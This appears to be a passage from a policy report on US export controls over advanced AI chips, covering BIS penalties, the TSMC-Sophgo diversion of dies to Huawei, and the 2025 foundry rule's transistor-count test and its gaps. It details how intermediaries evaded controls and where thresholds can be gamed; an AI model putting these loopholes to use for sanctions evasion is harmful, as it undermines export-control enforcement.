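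### What BIS can do to a foundry

BIS's *Penalties* lists criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. For administrative cases, which don't need a criminal conviction, the maximum fine in January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

The limit of twice the transaction's value matters more for a foundry. At $18,500 a wafer, an illegal order for 10,000 wafers would be worth $185 million, so the maximum fine would be $370 million if BIS treated the order as one violation. That is roughly one day of TSMC's 2025 revenue, which was about $120 billion. TSMC could afford that fine, but penalties can be larger. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company could face a penalty of more than $1 billion over dies that reached Huawei.

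An order denying export privileges can stop a company from obtaining items covered by US export law, and other businesses break the law if they take part in an export transaction with it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a temporary order without first hearing the company's side. BIS can keep that order in place for up to 180 days and then renew it. A foundry denied export privileges would get no new American machines and, before long, no spare parts or software updates.

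TSMC's dominance makes it a target for regulators but also makes a full denial order against it hard to imagine, because the order would halt production for Nvidia, Apple and AMD too.

Smaller measures are more believable as threats. BIS can send a company an individual notice that particular foreign-made items fall under US law and need a licence. An official can give the notice by phone, as long as a signed letter follows within two working days. BIS can also restrict equipment for a single site. In 2025 it withdrew the standing permissions that had let TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix bring American equipment into their factories in China, and then replaced them with annual approvals, which give Washington a regular opportunity to make demands.

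The November 2026 rule applies a similar threat to data centres. Those that already sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

### Taiwan's own law

Taiwan controls exports through a list of strategic high-tech commodities, under regulations that the Ministry of Economic Affairs issues under the Foreign Trade Act. In June 2025 the ministry added Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries to the accompanying list of restricted companies. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the government did not publicly announce the change when it updated the list, and that local companies would need approval to ship anything to the added companies. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) describes a narrower requirement in its summary of the official statement, a permit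 for controlled items, and counts 601 additions in total.

The listing covers direct sales to Huawei and SMIC, but smugglers normally use intermediaries. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with US* (Taipei Times, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Someone in Taiwan who sent an Nvidia server to Shanghai could therefore break American law without committing a specific Taiwanese export offence.

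The government plans to change this. In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, after which illegal shipments to China would bring criminal liability, but he gave no start date (自由時報, *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責*, 2026). A Tom's Hardware headline gives the penalty: *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. In early November the ministry still described the wider reform as a plan. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry intends to align local rules with the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States.

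The change would probably matter more to traders than to TSMC, which already has to follow American law. Taiwanese police and prosecutors could act against smugglers without relying on an American case. The change would also weaken the complaint that Washington is imposing its law on Taiwanese companies. Legal scholars disagree about how far a state may regulate goods that foreigners make and trade abroad. Some accept the American rules as a way of protecting national security, while others think BIS has stretched them too far.

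### South Korea's own law

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires companies to obtain a permit before exporting strategic goods, and violators can go to prison. The Korean control list largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Taiwan is not a member, but its control list draws on the same international lists. Wassenaar has no category equivalent to 3A090, so Samsung's obligations on AI accelerators come mainly from the United States.

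A second Korean law is meant to keep industrial technology that the government designates as nationally important from leaking to competitors. It can require Samsung to seek approval or notify the government before transferring advanced chip-making technology abroad, but it does not regulate whether a customer's chip contains a location check.

Washington has other ways to influence Samsung. The company needs American equipment, has memory factories in China that depend on the annual approvals, and is building a factory in Texas with American subsidies.

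### The US government's stake in Intel

The US government is a shareholder in Intel as well as a regulator. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. It paid with money Intel was already due to receive from federal programmes, mostly subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS Act.

The government has little formal control under the agreement. It has no seat on the board and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote its shares as the board recommends. It also received an option to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. The option discourages Intel from selling its factories.

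The US government's stake in Intel gives it no legal power to make the company add or check a governance feature. Its informal influence is probably greater, since Intel's managers are likely to listen to a large shareholder that also subsidises the company and approves its exports. Intel could be a willing first partner for a pilot scheme. But the stake creates a conflict of interest. If BIS placed costly requirements on TSMC, chip designers and foreign governments could reasonably suspect it of trying to send business to Intel.

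### Does a power to deny exports include a power to require a feature?

The foreign direct product rule does not mention governance features. BIS would need other authority to require them, most likely from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of its rules. The Act allows BIS to require export licences and attach conditions to them.

If BIS can refuse to let a chip go to Malaysia, it should be able to allow the shipment on condition that the chip can report its location. BIS already attaches demanding conditions to some exports. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China limits total shipments of a product to half of what its American customers receive. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers so that prohibited users can't gain remote access, which affects how the buyer runs its business long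 after the chips leave the factory.

Cloud computing offers an even better precedent for controlling chip features. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. In November 2026 BIS worked around this by attaching the new remote-access control to the export of the chips, without claiming authority over all cloud services. BIS could do the same for features by controlling the chip and using the licence terms to influence its design.

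An exception would work better than thousands of individual licences. BIS could let exporters ship accelerators to the five newly restricted countries without a licence if the chips have a working location check. Designers would not have to add one, but those who did would reach customers in Singapore and Malaysia sooner. BIS could also amend the manufacturing exception so that a foundry could rely on it only with an attestation from the designer. It already publishes an optional model certificate that companies can use to tell customers that an item could fall under the foreign direct product rule.

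This approach fails where buyers don't need a licence, as in Germany, because an exemption gives them nothing. BIS could create the incentive by restoring a worldwide licence requirement, but that would revive one of the most contested parts of the rule it has just withdrawn.

Export controls are harder to apply to chips used in the United States. If TSMC makes an accelerator in Arizona and an American company packages and installs it in Texas, nobody has exported anything. If TSMC makes it in Taiwan, the delivery to Texas is an import. BIS could regulate some of the transfers between companies in Taiwan along the way, but using that power to dictate the design of chips for American data centres would stretch a law about exports.

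This is the strongest argument that a universal requirement needs an act of Congress, and two recent Supreme Court decisions strengthen it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A rule that changed the design of every advanced AI chip would clearly be open to challenge under both decisions.

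The Export Control Reform Act also limits some licence conditions. For example, it forbids BIS to charge a fee for processing a licence application. Lawyers raised this in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Those shipments needed licences, and critics saw the payment as an unlawful fee for the licences.

A company would still struggle to challenge a feature condition in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute businesses normally use to challenge federal agencies. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, and few companies want to sue an agency whose licences they need. BIS could therefore impose a legally doubtful condition and never have to defend it.

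The legal risk would also depend on the feature's purpose. A location check helps BIS find out whether someone has diverted a chip to China, which is clearly within the aims of export control. A licence that limits how a lawful buyer in Germany trains its models is harder to justify, unless BIS can tie the limit to a specific security threat.

Congress could also give companies more certainty through the Chip Security Act or another statute. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, stopped enforcing it four months later and removed most of it in November 2026. Designing an accelerator takes longer than that. Nvidia would have good reason to hesitate before adding circuits to a 2029 chip to meet a condition that the next administration could cancel. A location check that needs only new firmware would be much less risky.

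## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei

TSMC states in its 2024 annual report that it stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020 to comply with the new American restrictions. Until then it had manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910, an AI accelerator. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made millions of dies that ended up in that chip's successors, the 910B and 910C. Another Chinese company, which denies any link to Huawei, ordered the dies. Alper of Reuters describes the 2025 foundry rule as a response to the case.

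### The orders and the teardown

TSMC's customer was Sophgo, a chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TechSpot, summarising Reuters, reports that after sanctions ended Huawei's access to TSMC, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. In a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, the House Select Committee on China (2026) writes that Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers as if the chips were its own products. TSMC made them on its 7-nanometre process. Industry sources cited by TrendForce say that the chips then went to China, where companies separated the dies and packaged them into AI processors.

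The diversion came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer. Each foundry's transistors and wiring have characteristic shapes and spacings, so analysts can usually identify a die's maker by comparing its cross-section with known samples.

At about the same time, Taipei Times (2024) reported that US officials had asked TSMC whether it was making phone or AI chips for Huawei, and that the company said it had a robust system for export compliance. GuruFocus' *TSMC Chips Found in Huawei AI Gear* reports that TSMC alerted the US and Taiwanese governments that month. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that it also stopped supplying Sophgo. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies to its Entity List, which bars exporters from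 supplying listed organisations with controlled goods without a licence. According to GuruFocus, the 16 included Sophgo and PowerAir, a Singapore company.

TSMC's own checks apparently missed the diversion. A private laboratory found it by opening a finished product, and by then Huawei had most or all of the dies.

### How many dies TSMC delivered

Published estimates of the number of dies range from more than 2 million to about 2.9 million. The lower figure comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the 910B and that Huawei held all of them. CSIS added that, if true, this was enough to make 1 million of the newer 910C chips, which use two dies each. Tom's Hardware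 described the dies as finished chips in its headline, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which doubles the apparent number of 910Cs.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, gave a higher number a month later. The Japan Times (2025), carrying a Reuters report, quotes his estimate that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C:

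800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2,900,000

The estimates may not conflict, because "more than 2 million" is only a minimum. The officials also described dies that Huawei already held, whereas Heim counted production that matched the design and inferred where it went.

The SemiAnalysis figure of 2.9 million dies is also consistent with the reported $500 million value of the orders. If a 7-nanometre wafer cost roughly $10,000, the orders covered about 50,000 wafers, or 58 good dies per wafer. About 80 dies of the 910B's reported size, 665 square millimetres, fit on a wafer. The implied yield of just over 70% is plausible for a mature process. The confirmation is weak because Patel and colleagues may have derived one figure from the other.

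Huawei kept producing Ascend accelerators after the shipments stopped. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 of them in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. They attributed much of this to a "die bank", or stockpile, of TSMC silicon, which they expected to last until about mid-2026. A teardown reported by Notebookcheck later found TSMC dies in the 910C too. Those dies could have come from the stockpile, so the finding does not prove that TSMC was still supplying Huawei.

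### The penalty under discussion

In April 2025, two people familiar with the Commerce Department's investigation told Reuters that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. A $1 billion fine would be the administrative maximum, twice the value of Sophgo's orders, and would equal about three days of TSMC's 2025 revenue.

Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined" this amount, a stronger claim than the Reuters report made. Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. Moolenaar's letter of August 2026 still called the penalty "potential", and there was no public sign of a settlement by early December.

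Any settlement would have to address what TSMC knew. Two restrictions applied to the dies. One barred unlicensed sales to Huawei, and TSMC can argue that Sophgo concealed the real buyer. The other barred unlicensed sales of powerful AI chips to anyone in China. Bernstein's figure for the 910B's total processing performance (TPP) is above the threshold for category 3A090.a, and the chip has a single processor die. So from November 2023 at the latest, TSMC would have needed a licence to ship the dies to China even if Sophgo had wanted them for itself.

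In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. A published warning sign therefore weakens a foundry's claim that it did not know.

### Red Flag 19

In October 2023, BIS published five new warning signs, which it calls "red flags", and added 13 Chinese companies involved in advanced chip design to the Entity List. Sophgo was not added until 2025, so a search of the list for its name in 2024 would have found nothing.

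Red Flag 19, aimed at foundries, applied when a customer ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or a component or computer containing such a chip. The foundry then had to treat a licence requirement as highly likely, whatever performance the customer had stated, and ask about the use, the user and the destination. If the answers left doubts, it was supposed to request BIS's opinion or apply for a licence.

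The combination describes a finished accelerator such as Nvidia's A100, which has 54.2 billion transistors and HBM. Sophgo ordered dies without packaging, so TSMC delivered no memory with them. The transistor count was probably too low as well. At the A100's transistor density, a 665-square-millimetre die on the same 7-nanometre generation would hold about 44 billion. A finished 910C, with two dies and HBM, would have had well over 50 billion by the same estimate, but it was assembled in China, where TSMC could not see it.

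In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the threshold was also too high to catch some complete chips, because the performance-density test also covers much less powerful chips if their density is at least 5.92. A scaled-down A100, for example, could meet that test and still fall below the threshold.

| Chip | Die area | Transistors | TPP | Performance density | In 3A090.a? | More than 50 billion transistors? |
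|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 826 mm² | 54.2 billion | 4,992 | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
| Half an A100 | 413 mm² | 27.1 billion | 2,496 | 6.04 | Yes, if for data centres | No |
| One third of an A100 | 275 mm² | 18.1 billion | 1,664 | 6.04 | Yes, if for data centres | No |

Real chips don't shrink in exact proportion, because some circuits, such as memory connections, take up a similar area whatever the chip's size. But newer designs widen the gap. One ninth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,760 with only 9 billion transistors, fewer than many phone processors have.

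Because weaker chips are exempt if they are not meant for data centres, the foundry could count the transistors correctly and still depend on the customer's account of who would buy the product.

### What a closer inspection would have caught

Three things went wrong or could have in the Sophgo case: a false statement about the customer, a false or incomplete statement about the chip, and the foundry not seeing the final package. Inspecting the design would have helped most with the second.

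It is unclear what Sophgo told TSMC about their performance, but TSMC knew the dies were very large and used an advanced process. The layout would also have shown many repeated compute blocks and, along the edges, the dense connections that HBM needs. An engineer checking for AI accelerators would have had good reason to suspect that this was one, even without calculating its TPP.

BIS gives two reasons why foundries might not have examined their customers' designs. Their contracts may forbid them to analyse confidential files, and performance is difficult to judge from a design file. The contracts are easier to fix, because a regulator can require foundries to insist on different terms. BIS instead chose measures that are simpler to check, and the 2025 rule presumes that advanced logic chips need a licence unless the companies involved show otherwise. Since November 2026, foundries can no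 longer rely on customers' specifications to judge a design's performance, according to Morales (2026), *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

A design file does not normally reveal who is really paying for a chip, but Sophgo's may have. Tom's Hardware's article on the halted shipments says that the chip closely resembled Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. TSMC might have traced the chip to Huawei by comparing the new layout with its old files. That method works only when the foundry has already made something similar for the restricted company, so it would miss a disguised customer with an entirely new design.

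Asking about Sophgo's business would have been more useful. A company that sells AI processors by the hundred thousand normally has known customers, servers that use its chips, and software that runs on them. TSMC could have asked Sophgo which product needed millions of large dies, then checked whether it was selling in similar quantities.

Inspection would not have let TSMC follow the dies after delivery either. Bloomberg's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) reports the company's argument that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the final products. Taipei Times (2025) gives the example of Qualcomm and MediaTek, which order phone processors from TSMC that phone makers such as Xiaomi put in their products. The argument is reasonable for a phone processor, which may go into dozens of phone models, but weaker for a die as large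 as the 910B's, which has few plausible uses.

Packaging matters most when each die is below the limits on its own. In BIS's example, a customer orders a die just under the transistor threshold and pays a separate packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the performance limits. The foundry could inspect the layout thoroughly and still not know how many dies would go into each package, so it would need information from the packaging company. But in the Sophgo case, a single die exceeded the performance threshold, so TSMC could have identified the problem before packaging.

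### Later allegations

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that Huawei kept using TSMC after the Sophgo case. They think that TSMC made Huawei's Kunpeng 930, a processor for ordinary servers, on its 5-nanometre process, and that shell companies ordered network switches for Huawei's AI systems. An earlier SemiAnalysis article mentioned a rumour that another intermediary was still obtaining wafers for Huawei, but SemiAnalysis could not verify it.

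If the Kunpeng allegation is true, even a perfect test for AI accelerators would have missed the chip, because a general-purpose server processor does far fewer AI calculations than an accelerator. TSMC was barred from making it mainly because Huawei was the buyer, so only better checks on the customer would have stopped the order.

Another alleged scheme used a permitted logic chip to get restricted memory into China. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, but companies could still ship HBM packaged with a processor within the performance limits. According to the two SemiAnalysis articles, the distributor CoAsia supplied Samsung memory to the design company Faraday, which had a packaging company, SPIL, mount it beside a cheap 16-nanometre die. Buyers in China could then remove the memory and reuse it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe the trade stopped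 after they exposed it. Inspecting the logic die would have revealed nothing illegal, because the restricted part was the memory next to it.

Moolenaar wrote in his letter that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over concerns like those about Sophgo, but he did not name them. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July that foundries might again be able to supply unvetted intermediaries, because BIS had not confirmed that it was enforcing the licence requirement behind the 2025 rule. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring it. Of all these cases, only Sophgo's is based on a published teardown.

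## The 2025 US rule on foundries and its transistor count

BIS published the foundry rule on 16 January 2025 and expected companies to comply from 31 January. Until then, a foundry could generally accept a customer's description of a chip unless it noticed a warning sign. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry is a data-centre accelerator in category 3A090.a unless the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise.

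### The decision procedure

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 text, a foundry works through these steps:

1. It checks how it made the chip. The presumption covers every logic chip from a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, and every logic chip with non-planar transistors.
2. It checks who designed the chip. If the designer is approved or authorised, a datasheet or attestation that puts the chip's TPP and performance density outside 3A090.a removes the presumption.
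3. It checks who packages the chip. If the foundry does so itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, it can remove the presumption by attesting that the finished package holds fewer transistors than a set limit.
4. If one of 24 approved packaging companies does the work instead, that company can give the same attestation.
5. If no route is open, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip for data centres and follow every licence requirement for that category.

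Any one of the three routes is enough. In November 2026 BIS closed some of them to designers in certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

Foundries choose their own node names, so BIS defines "16/14 nanometres" by a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap. A foundry can't avoid the presumption by renaming its process.

The words "for data centres" exempt weaker chips made for other uses. But BIS also presumes that a chip is meant for data centres, so a foundry can't clear one just because an unlisted customer describes it as a gaming processor.

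Only foundries and packaging companies have to make the presumption, so a distributor that resells phone processors does not. The presumption no longer applies once a chip is inside a computer that has its own export category. BIS expected the rule to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packaging company.

### The limits, and the missing year

For the two packaging routes, the limit depends on whether the package contains HBM and on the year the company completes the export.

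| Export completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The 2028 row shows the basic limit of 30 billion transistors because the rule doesn't raise it for that year. BIS set the basic limit with no end date and added higher limits for packages without HBM only "in 2027" and "in 2029 or thereafter". A chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029. A wafer started in 2027 would face the lower limit if it shipped in January 2028.

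The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably intended the 35 billion transistor limit to run through 2028, since the limits otherwise rise over time. But the explanation it published with the rule has the same two dates, and so does a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS amended the same note in April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only the dates for designers. A foundry planning shipments for 2028 would be safest keeping to the 30 billion limit or asking BIS for an advisory opinion.

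Lawyers have also differed on how the limits combine. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, treats them as two conditions that a foundry must meet together, although the text joins them with "or". The two readings give the same answer in 2027 and from 2029, because any chip below 30 billion transistors is also below 35 or 40 billion. They could differ only in a year with no higher limit.

A worse error appears in the paragraph about chips without a valid attestation. Read literally, it makes foundries presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* the limit, so the presumption would apply to small chips but not large ones. BIS's own explanation uses "exceeding" instead, and the rest of the note makes sense only with that wording.

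### How to count the transistors

A foundry doesn't have to count real transistors. It can estimate the number for each die from the process and the die's size:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the node × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, even if the design uses fewer. The foundry or packaging company then adds up the results for every logic die in the package that is made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process or has non-planar transistors. The total excludes memory stacks and planar logic dies from older processes.

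BIS did not publish a list of densities. Analysts usually put TSMC's densest 7-nanometre circuits at about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 7-nanometre die reaches the basic limit at

30,000 million ÷ 90 million ≈ 333 square millimetres

which is a square about 18 millimetres on each side.

The usual estimate for TSMC's 16-nanometre process is about 29 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, 30 billion transistors would need about 1,034 square millimetres, but the largest die that current equipment can print in one piece is about 858. Under this formula, a single 16-nanometre die can't reach 30 billion transistors, however powerful it is.

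| Process | Density per mm² | Area at 30 billion | Area at 35 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 million | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 90 million | 333 mm² | 389 mm² | 444 mm² |
| 5 nm | 170 million | 176 mm² | 206 mm² | 235 mm² |

The total for the package matters because a designer can divide a large chip into smaller dies. Suppose a package without HBM holds two 7-nanometre dies of 180 square millimetres each:

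2 × 180 × 90 million = 32.4 billion

Each die has only 16.2 billion transistors, but together they have 32.4 billion, which exceeds the basic limit, so the package would pass in 2027 and fail in 2028. Many designers also add a separate die for input and output. A 100-square-millimetre die made on a 16-nanometre process adds 2.9 billion transistors and brings the total to 35.3 billion, just over the 2027 limit. The same die made on an older process with flat transistors adds nothing to the count.

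The die size at which a chip reaches 30 billion transistors also depends on which density the foundry uses in the calculation. Designers of fast processors often choose larger, quicker transistors, which lowers the density. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7-nanometre process, has only about 66 million transistors per square millimetre, and at that density a die would reach 30 billion at about 455 square millimetres. BIS's definition refers to the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" in the space, which suggests using the higher density the process allows and therefore gives a smaller die.

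For borderline cases, BIS allows the foundry or packaging company to estimate the actual number of transistors by running standard design-checking software on the layout file. This is more precise than the simple formula, which needs only the die's dimensions and the name of the process. However, it requires the customer's layout file, and contracts may restrict what a foundry can do with that file.

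### What the count catches and misses

The rule would have stopped the Sophgo orders. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, each die has an approximated transistor count of about 60 billion, twice the limit. Even the 44 billion estimated from the A100's density exceeds the limit. Sophgo could not have used the designer route, because BIS excludes companies headquartered in China. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence, however convincing Sophgo's account of its business was.

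The count is much less reliable for smaller or more specialised chips. The American company Groq designed its first accelerator for running AI models and had GlobalFoundries make it on a 14-nanometre process. The chip has 26.8 billion transistors on a 725-square-millimetre die and no HBM. Groq advertised up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of

750 × 8 = 6,000

That is well above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. If an unlisted company ordered the same chip today, a foundry that packaged it could truthfully attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the presumption would no longer apply.

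Groq's chip also shows that the formula doesn't always overestimate. BIS expects the result to be higher than the true count, so a foundry can trust a figure below the limit. But this chip has about 37 million transistors per square millimetre, more than the usual estimate for 14- and 16-nanometre logic, because much of it is on-chip memory, whose cells fit together more tightly than logic circuits.

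Newer processes widen the gap between size and computing power. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a performance density of 19.4. If a designer shrank it in exact proportion, the two counting methods would allow the following chips:

| Counting method | Largest die below 30 billion | Approximate TPP | In 3A090.a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density × area, at 170 million per mm² | 176 mm² | 3,400 | Yes, if for data centres |
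| Count from the layout file | 305 mm² | 5,900 | Yes |

The more accurate method allows a more powerful chip, because real accelerators have transistor densities below the maximum. Even allowing for circuits that don't shrink in proportion, there is a large gap between the limit and the weakest chip in 3A090.a.

An attestation removes only the presumption. A chip that meets the performance tests stays in 3A090.a whatever its transistor count. A foundry that knows the chip's real TPP therefore still needs any licence the category requires, but the risk is that it doesn't know the TPP.

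The transistor count also covers chips that pose no such risk. MediaTek says its Dimensity 9400, a phone processor from 2024, has 29.1 billion transistors. A slightly larger successor would exceed 30 billion, but a phone chip that performs 50 trillion 8-bit AI operations per second has a TPP of only 400 from those operations. MediaTek is an approved designer and can use its datasheet instead, while a phone company in China that designs a similar chip has to rely on the count.

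Chips for driver assistance can have the same problem. A chip that performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,000, so it falls outside 3A090.a as long as nobody designs or markets it for data centres. On a 5-nanometre process, a 250-square-millimetre version has an approximated transistor count of 42.5 billion, above even the 2029 limit.

HBM makes no difference to a package below 30 billion transistors, so a package like those in the alleged Faraday scheme, with restricted memory beside a single 16-nanometre die, would pass the transistor count. BIS covers some of these cases through a separate control on HBM elsewhere in the rule. That control includes memory permanently attached to a die that serves only as a control interface but excludes packages whose main function is processing, so someone has to decide which kind a given package is.

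### Why BIS chose quantities it could check

BIS accepted these errors because it wanted figures that didn't depend on the customer's honesty. TPP would be a better guide to a chip's power, but a dishonest designer can understate it. BIS pointed out that the foundry can verify the process node immediately, and the foundry and the packaging company can verify the transistor count by talking to each other.

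Companies had also asked for clearer instructions, and BIS responded with what it called "objective, bright-line rules", which an engineer can apply in minutes. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, BIS also wanted to see these transactions directly.

The transistor count is a crude measure, but the designer route limits the harm it can do. BIS estimated that designers in Taiwan and the other eligible countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and these designers can usually attest to TPP itself. The transistor count therefore matters most for designers outside that group, especially Chinese ones.

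However, BIS was too confident about the chips that pass. It considered a chip below the limits "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, which is fair for a finished chip meant to compete with Nvidia's best products. But a buyer who can't get large accelerators may accept many small ones, and BIS set no limit on how many of these a customer can order. Such a buyer would need more packages, networking and electricity for the same computing power, so evasion would be expensive but still possible.

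### The approved packaging companies

BIS named 24 packaging companies when it published the rule. They include the packaging specialists ASE and Amkor, and five companies that also run foundries: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC. The list also includes Fabrinet, HT Micron and Nepes. BIS started with companies that already handled advanced logic chips and had their headquarters outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, then vetted each one with other US agencies, using public and government information.

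A packaging company that is not on the list can apply to join it. The company must describe its ownership, any links to governments or armed forces, the advanced chips it expects to handle and how it keeps records, and must agree to let US officials inspect its sites. A committee of several agencies considers its compliance history and its ability to prevent diversion, among other factors. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. A refusal creates no new licence requirement, and BIS can suspend or remove a listed company.

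The list works only if the companies on it report accurately, but some of them, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, are known mainly for testing chips. A company that only tests a die may never learn what else goes into the package.

BIS also left unclear whether it matters where an approved company packages a chip. A foundry that packages its own chips must do so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but the text has no such condition for approved packaging companies, several of which have had factories in China. If one of them packages a chip there, its attestation seems to count, even though the finished chip is already in the country the controls are meant to keep it out of.

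### What the industry asked BIS to change

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, sent BIS detailed comments in March 2025. It did not object to using a transistor count. Most of its requests concerned small chips and practical problems in getting an attestation.

The association's broadest request was to exempt every chip with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that such chips are far below the level that worries BIS and are unlikely to train AI models. The exemption would remove paperwork for a huge number of ordinary products. But it would also cover an H100 shrunk to one ninth of its size, which belongs in 3A090.a if its maker sells it for data centres. Designers can also join small dies in one package, so exempting each die separately would defeat the purpose of adding up their transistors. For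 this reason, the association offered a narrower exemption that would not cover chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection.

Prototypes raise a different problem. Customers often share a "multi-project wafer" to split the cost of testing new designs, and each receives a few hundred dies. The association wanted BIS to exempt these wafers or let the foundry attest to the transistor count before packaging. As a fallback, it suggested a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared run. Six hundred chips as powerful as Groq's would have a combined TPP of 3.6 million, equivalent to about 230 H100s. That is a small cluster, but a customer could book several runs, so a yearly cap would be safer. The association also asked BIS to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process and gets back after packaging. These chips carry little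 risk of diversion.

The timing of the attestation also causes trouble for ordinary production. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs an attestation from the approved packaging company before it ships the wafers. The package doesn't exist yet, so the packaging company can only attest to a plan. The association proposed letting foundries ship to approved packaging companies without an attestation. This looks reasonable, because the presumption also applies to the packaging company when it ships the finished chips, and by then it can count the dies. But BIS would lose a check before the silicon leaves the foundry.

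The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no calculations and which designers scatter across a layout to keep the surface even during manufacture. Dummies don't affect the simple formula, which depends only on area. For the layout-file method, BIS refers to "both active and passive" transistors, which could include dummies. A chip with 29 billion working transistors and 2 billion dummies might therefore pass or fail depending on whether the dummies are counted.

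BIS listed parent companies without stating whether their subsidiaries count as approved, and the association also asked BIS to include them. ASE Technology Holding, for example, owns SPIL, which SemiAnalysis named in its account of the Faraday scheme. Including subsidiaries would spare multinational companies many separate applications, but would also approve businesses that BIS might not have examined individually.

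Finally, the association asked BIS to limit new listings to companies that design or package chips, and to exclude those that only test them. In its view, only the company that assembles the package can validate the transistor count. BIS could accept this without weakening the rule, because the company that can see every die would make the attestation.

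## Approved chip designers and the narrowing of the other exemptions

BIS lets approved designers, which it has vetted and named on a public list, rely on their own datasheet or attestation instead of a transistor count. It provisionally lets authorised designers, which are unlisted companies from certain countries, do the same. Other designers depended on the two packaging routes until 19 November 2026, when BIS closed those routes to designers from China, Singapore, Malaysia and many other countries.

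### The first 33 companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security put 33 companies on the first list in January 2025. The table groups them by main business, though several would fit in more than one row.

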